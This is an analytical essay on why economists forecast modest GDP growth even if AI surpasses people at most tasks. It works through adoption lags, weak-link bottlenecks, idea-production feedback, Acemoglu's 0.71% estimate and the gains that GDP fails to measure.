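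The speed of adoption matters because the same total gain means faster annual growth when it is spread over fewer years. Suppose AI will eventually double output. Spread over 50 years, this adds 1.4% a year. Over 20 years it adds 3.5%, over ten years 7.2%, and over five years 14.9%. Two people could therefore agree on AI's eventual effect on the economy and still forecast very different growth rates.

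The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is spreading quickly, but it's much less clear that output is responding. In a March 2026 review of the research, Karger and colleagues describe generative AI as spreading faster than the usual data collection can track. They cite a finding by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to other workers, a gap the same three researchers put at 19% in an August 2026 update. If AI is the cause, it changed hiring within four years of ChatGPT's release, far sooner than electricity changed factories. But researchers in Denmark found a similar decline that had little to do with which firms had adopted AI. Firms can also hire fewer beginners without producing more.

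A second reply is that very capable AI could speed up its own adoption. Electrification was slow partly because owners had to redesign their factories around the new motors. The AI in the rapid scenario could do much of the equivalent work, such as rewriting a firm's software and training its staff. This seems plausible but is largely untested, and even very good AI could not make a regulator or a hospital board decide immediately.

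Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, but a weaker reason to expect low growth in 2045–2049. A Goldman Sachs study summarised by Cunningham assumes that productivity booms begin about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted the technology. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the boom would begin in the early 2040s and could easily still be under way in 2045. Some economists avoid this conclusion by assuming that most of AI's effect will be over by about 2045.

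### Tasks that AI cannot do

Another reason for modest growth in economists' growth models is that the tasks AI can't do limit the value of the ones it can. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the limiting tasks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a seal failed, however well the other parts worked.

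At a hypothetical restaurant, each meal takes an hour of cooking and an hour of serving. If machines do all the cooking, the cooks can become waiters, and the restaurant can serve twice as many meals. It can't serve more than that, because each meal still needs an hour of serving. Cooking and serving are perfect complements here, meaning that more of one can't make up for less of the other.

In most businesses there is some room to substitute. A restaurant with free cooking might offer more elaborate food and less service. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It's 0 for perfect complements and rises as substitution gets easier. If all tasks are equally important, people do all of them at first, and a share *s* of them becomes free, then output grows by a factor of:

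(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

If half of all tasks become free, output doubles when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0 and quadruples when σ is 0.5. Spread over 20 years, these gains add 3.5 and 7.2 percentage points to annual growth, respectively.

The formula assumes that workers whose tasks become free move to the remaining ones. Jones and Tonetti use a stricter version in which these workers don't move. This makes the exponent σ ÷ (1 − σ) and the gains much smaller. The table shows how many times larger output becomes, with the extra yearly growth over 20 years in brackets. It includes σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use.

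| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 (3.5%) | 2.7 (5.1%) | 4 (7.2%) | 1.3 (1.5%) |
| 80% | 5 (8.4%) | 10 (12.2%) | 25 (17.5%) | 2.0 (3.5%) |
| 95% | 20 (16.2%) | 72 (23.9%) | 400 (34.9%) | 3.6 (6.6%) |

Bottlenecks limit growth substantially if AI automates 50% of tasks, but they may not keep growth modest if it automates 95%. They cap output, but if the cap is 72 times today's level, the economy can grow explosively for decades before reaching it. The result depends heavily on whether displaced workers can move into the remaining jobs, for example whether a programmer can become a nurse. That question gets much less attention than σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

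Jones and Tonetti's examples show why impressive AI might hardly affect GDP at first. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. Making every task it performs infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. These examples assume that workers don't change jobs. If the cognitive workers, who are half of the workforce, moved to the remaining jobs and the stock of machines stayed the same, the gain from cognitive labour would be closer to a half.

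The limit disappears if machines can do every task. Output then depends only on machines, and machines can build more machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests adding "digital workers" to the model. Firms could add more of these workers by investing, whereas the number of human workers grows slowly however much firms spend. Coey also objects that Jones and Tonetti let new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, when in practice inventors would concentrate on the worst bottleneck because it would be the most profitable one to remove.

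It is uncertain how close the rapid scenario comes to "every task". Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people will probably keep for at least several decades: calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. In the rapid scenario, robots can fix the plumbing in any home and AI negotiates book contracts, so the rewiring and negotiating jobs look much less safe. The others may last because people want a human to do them. One superforecaster in the study by Karger and colleagues similarly listed actors, politicians, judges and some cooks, and guessed that such work would occupy about 10% of adults in 2050, with perhaps another 15% in jobs that do not exist yet.

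Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation sooner. The blogger forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. They disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the last few tasks, which makes the dispute hard to classify as one about either AI or economics.

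### Energy, ageing and politics

Energy and construction constrain growth in the short run. One economist expected GDP growth to change little by 2030 because "power plants and robots need to be built first". The survey gave respondents an estimate that AI used 1% of US electricity in 2024, and an Epoch AI estimate that this could reach the order of 10% by 2030. A tenfold increase in six years would be difficult, but another fifteen years would allow much more time to build power plants and chip factories, particularly with capable robots to help.

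*Explosive growth from AI automation* objects that critics often name a physical limit without working out how much growth it would allow. This is a good objection, because a limit of 20% a year would rule out 30% growth but wouldn't support a forecast of 3.5%. One economist in the 2025–26 study named 20% as the upper limit of sustainable growth, citing natural resources, politics and how much people can consume. That is nearly six times the median economist's forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress.

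Ageing reduces growth because retired people no longer produce, and with low immigration there are fewer workers to replace them. This matters in the slow scenario, but robots that can work in any factory or home would largely solve the problem. The effect of ageing is also too small to explain much of the gap, since official long-run forecasts of about 1.7% already allow for it and are only 0.7 percentage points below recent growth.

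Another economist argued that if AI's gains go to a few rich owners, ordinary people may not have enough money to buy what the economy can produce. But the owners could spend their profits on more machines and data centres, and that spending also counts towards GDP. In models of explosive growth, much of the extra output goes into such investment. Investment can replace consumer demand for a long time, but only if investors believe someone will eventually want the output.

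Political resistance is harder to dismiss, because it could grow as AI improves. One economist thought no US government could survive unemployment above 15–20%, and so expected policymakers to protect jobs or provide income that doesn't depend on work. Political pressure doesn't necessarily slow growth, because sending people money, unlike protecting jobs, wouldn't keep humans doing some tasks that machines could do better.

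Disasters are also more plausible with powerful AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the dangers forward, since damaging one link can do great harm. Jones's example is someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Fear of disaster is a reason to forecast a wide range of growth rates, but only sometimes a reason to forecast low growth. One economist in the study by Karger and colleagues put at least a 10% chance on catastrophe by 2050, and entered −100% growth as the 10th percentile and 20% growth for the best case.

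### Steady growth through many inventions

Jones observes that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed close to 2% a year. Several European panellists made a similar argument in the Kent Clark Center's 2023 poll. Charles Wyplosz of the Geneva Graduate Institute, for instance, asked where the growth effect of social media had gone.

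Jones and Tonetti's account of US growth offers one explanation for this stability. They estimate that 87% of TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if machines had kept improving. Better machines helped mainly because businesses kept using them for more tasks. Computing improved enormously but raised growth little, because computers did only a small part of the work.

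The estimate needs some caution because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". But if their explanation is right, the historical argument depends on the bottleneck argument. People still had to do many essential tasks, which kept past inventions from causing explosive growth. That record therefore provides little evidence about an economy in which people no longer have to do those tasks.

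Also, no past invention could do most of the inventing itself. At present, a country that wants to double its research effort needs roughly twice as many researchers, who take decades to raise and educate. If AI can do the research, new ideas raise output, part of that output pays for more AI researchers, and they find more ideas. Karger and colleagues summarise a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023) of models in which AI automates both production and research. Growth in these models can become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising and output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy could do that, but nothing inside the model stops the acceleration.

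The opposing force is that ideas get harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the flow of new ideas is:

new ideas = constant × (research spending)^λ × (stock of ideas)^φ

They set λ to 1 and φ to −2. With these values, doubling research spending doubles the flow of ideas, but doubling the stock of existing ideas cuts the flow to a quarter.

A number they call Φ shows which force wins. It's roughly the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when the whole economy, including its research budget, becomes 1% larger. If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the one before, and growth settles at:

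long-run growth per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

At 1 or above, the feedback never dies away, and with a growing population, growth explodes.

When Jones and Tonetti base the model on the history of US private business, Φ is 0.95. With population growing 1% a year, growth per person eventually reaches 19% a year, but it is still only 2.5% in 2075. When they assume the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, Φ is about 2. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

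When Φ is near 1, small changes in it have large effects on long-run growth. A Φ of 0.90 would give growth of 9%, while 0.97 would give 32%. Coey doubts that λ and φ would stay the same as AI improves, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work. If φ rose from −2 to −1, Φ in the private business version would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for explosive growth. Nobody can measure φ for a world in which AI does most research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* similarly advises caution about its own estimate because economists have never tested their growth models under such conditions.

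Research could have weak links as well. Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The rapid scenario assumes that AI removes much of this bottleneck, but slow clinical trials or long waits for a particle accelerator could still hold up some fields.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, who developed an earlier version of the task model, asked how AI could be compatible with the steady growth of the past. According to Jones and Tonetti, bottlenecks can limit growth in that model too, but growth becomes explosive if AI fully automates both production and research. Some of the economists most closely associated with the bottleneck argument therefore accept that explosive growth is possible. They disagree with proponents of explosive growth about how likely full automation is and how long it would take.

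### Acemoglu's 0.71%

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which lets economists add up small improvements across an economy. In this approach, the gain in total productivity is the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Three of the inputs are the 20% of tasks that AI can affect, the 23% of those that firms automate within ten years, and the 27% saving in labour costs. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, and a labour share of about 57% gives Acemoglu's total:

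0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071, or 0.71% over ten years

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is too high, because the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn. When he accounts for tasks that are harder to learn, his estimate falls to 0.53%.

The table changes one input at a time. The values of 80% are only illustrations of what the rapid scenario might mean.

| Input | Acemoglu | AI can do more tasks | Firms also automate more of them | Each task also saves more |
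|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those that firms automate within ten years | 23% | 23% | 80% | 80% |
| Labour cost saved per task | 27% | 27% | 27% | 80% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.71% | 2.8% | 9.8% | 29% |

The first input is clearly too low for the rapid scenario, since AI that surpasses people at most tasks can affect far more than a fifth of them.

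It partly overturns the second. AI in the scenario costs no more than a human professional, so most automation should at least break even. Firms could still be slow to adopt AI, however.

The third input is the most uncertain. AI that costs exactly as much as a person meets the scenario's definition but saves nothing. Jones and Tonetti argue similarly that in past automation, firms switched to a machine when it became as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself added almost nothing to productivity. The gain came later because the machine kept improving, while the worker would not have. The size of a boom would depend on how far AI's costs fall after it matches people, which the survey did not specify.

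Even with all three inputs at 80%, the calculation gives 29% over ten years, or about 2.6% a year. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, and this is a large one. If costs fall by 29%, the same resources can produce 41% more (1 ÷ 0.71), or about 3.5% a year. That would be exceptionally fast TFP growth for a decade, but still far from explosive growth.

The method can't easily produce explosive growth because it counts a single round of savings on existing tasks and leaves out entirely new products and feedback from faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effects on the whole economy but immediately excludes the most important ones. The omission matters less over ten years with 2024's AI, which is what Acemoglu set out to study. Using the 0.71% as a forecast for a world in which AI does most research would be a serious mistake.

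Historical comparisons also give higher figures than Acemoglu's. Cunningham reports that Aghion and Bunel compared AI with earlier technologies as well as using the task formula. AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and 1.3 points if it matched the arrival of electricity in Europe in the 1920s. Economists who compare AI with electricity are therefore not necessarily predicting a small effect by ordinary standards.

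### Gains that GDP misses

One economist with a low forecast wrote that many uses of ChatGPT involve no payment and so add little to GDP. For example, someone who gets free help with a tax form may save an hour and an adviser's fee. The free help adds no sale to GDP, and GDP falls by the amount of the fee unless the person spends that money on something else.

Household robots create a similar problem. GDP doesn't count unpaid work such as washing dishes or looking after one's own children. If a family buys a robot to do the housework, GDP includes the purchase but not the value of the family's extra free time. The rapid scenario, in which robots can work in any home, could therefore improve daily life much more than GDP growth would reflect.

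Statisticians also struggle to measure quality. If an online tutor becomes twice as good but costs the same, statisticians should record a fall in the price of tutoring. If they miss the improvement, it doesn't show up in real GDP. If 5% of spending goes on services that improve by 10% a year and no one records the improvement, measured growth will be about half a percentage point too low. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, but Cunningham notes that this estimate leaves out new products and changes in quality.

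The same economist thought cheaper medical diagnoses would reduce the value that doctors add to GDP. This is right for GDP in current dollars, but real GDP corrects for falling prices. Suppose a country spends 10% of its income on diagnoses, and AI cuts their price by 90%. If people have the same number of diagnoses, real output of diagnoses doesn't change, and patients can spend the savings on other things. But diagnoses now make up only about 1% of spending, so doubling their number adds roughly 1% to real GDP instead of 10%. As AI makes some things abundant, their share of spending gradually falls, and growth depends more on the things AI can't provide. This is the same bottleneck effect, and it would occur even if GDP were measured perfectly.

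Firms' preparations for AI can distort the figures too. When a company reorganises its work around AI, its staff spend time building something valuable that official statistics mostly ignore. Productivity looks too low at first and too high later, when the company benefits from the work. One economist, using a published model of this pattern, assumed that the statistics would understate TFP by 5% in the early years and overstate it by 10% after 25 to 30 years.

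Measurement problems are a good reason not to treat GDP growth as a full measure of AI's benefits, but they explain little of the gap between the forecasts. Statisticians would have to miss more than three-quarters of growth every year to record true growth of 15% as 3.5%.

### If AI surpasses people at most tasks

The economists' forecast of 3.3% growth for 2025–2029 is reasonable even in the rapid scenario, because the period ends before AI reaches its full abilities. Slow adoption and shortages of power and chips are enough on their own to justify it.

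The forecast of 3.5% growth for 2045–2049 is much harder to defend. By then, firms would have had about fifteen years to adopt the technology and build the power plants it needs. Robots would have filled many of the jobs left vacant as the population aged. The long record of steady growth would be a poor guide, because it comes from economies in which people did most of the essential work.

Bottlenecks could still hold growth down, but only if enough of them remained. The economists expected 2.0% growth in the slow scenario and 3.5% in the rapid one, so they think rapid progress adds 1.5 percentage points. If 80% of tasks became free and workers moved to the rest, output would grow at least fivefold. An extra 1.5% a year would take more than a century to produce that gain. If the workers couldn't move and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.3, output would only double,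 which would take about 46 years at the same rate. An economist who expects 3.5% growth under rapid progress needs to believe that something like the second case holds, that AI will remain nearly as expensive as the people it replaces, or that most of the boom will be over by 2045.

Of the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth, politics holds up best if AI becomes very capable. Governments could reserve jobs for people, restrict the technology or fail to prevent a disaster, and better AI would give them more cause to act. But this is a prediction about what societies will allow, and economists have no special record of accuracy on that subject. The median of 3.5% gives little indication of how many economists were relying on this reason.
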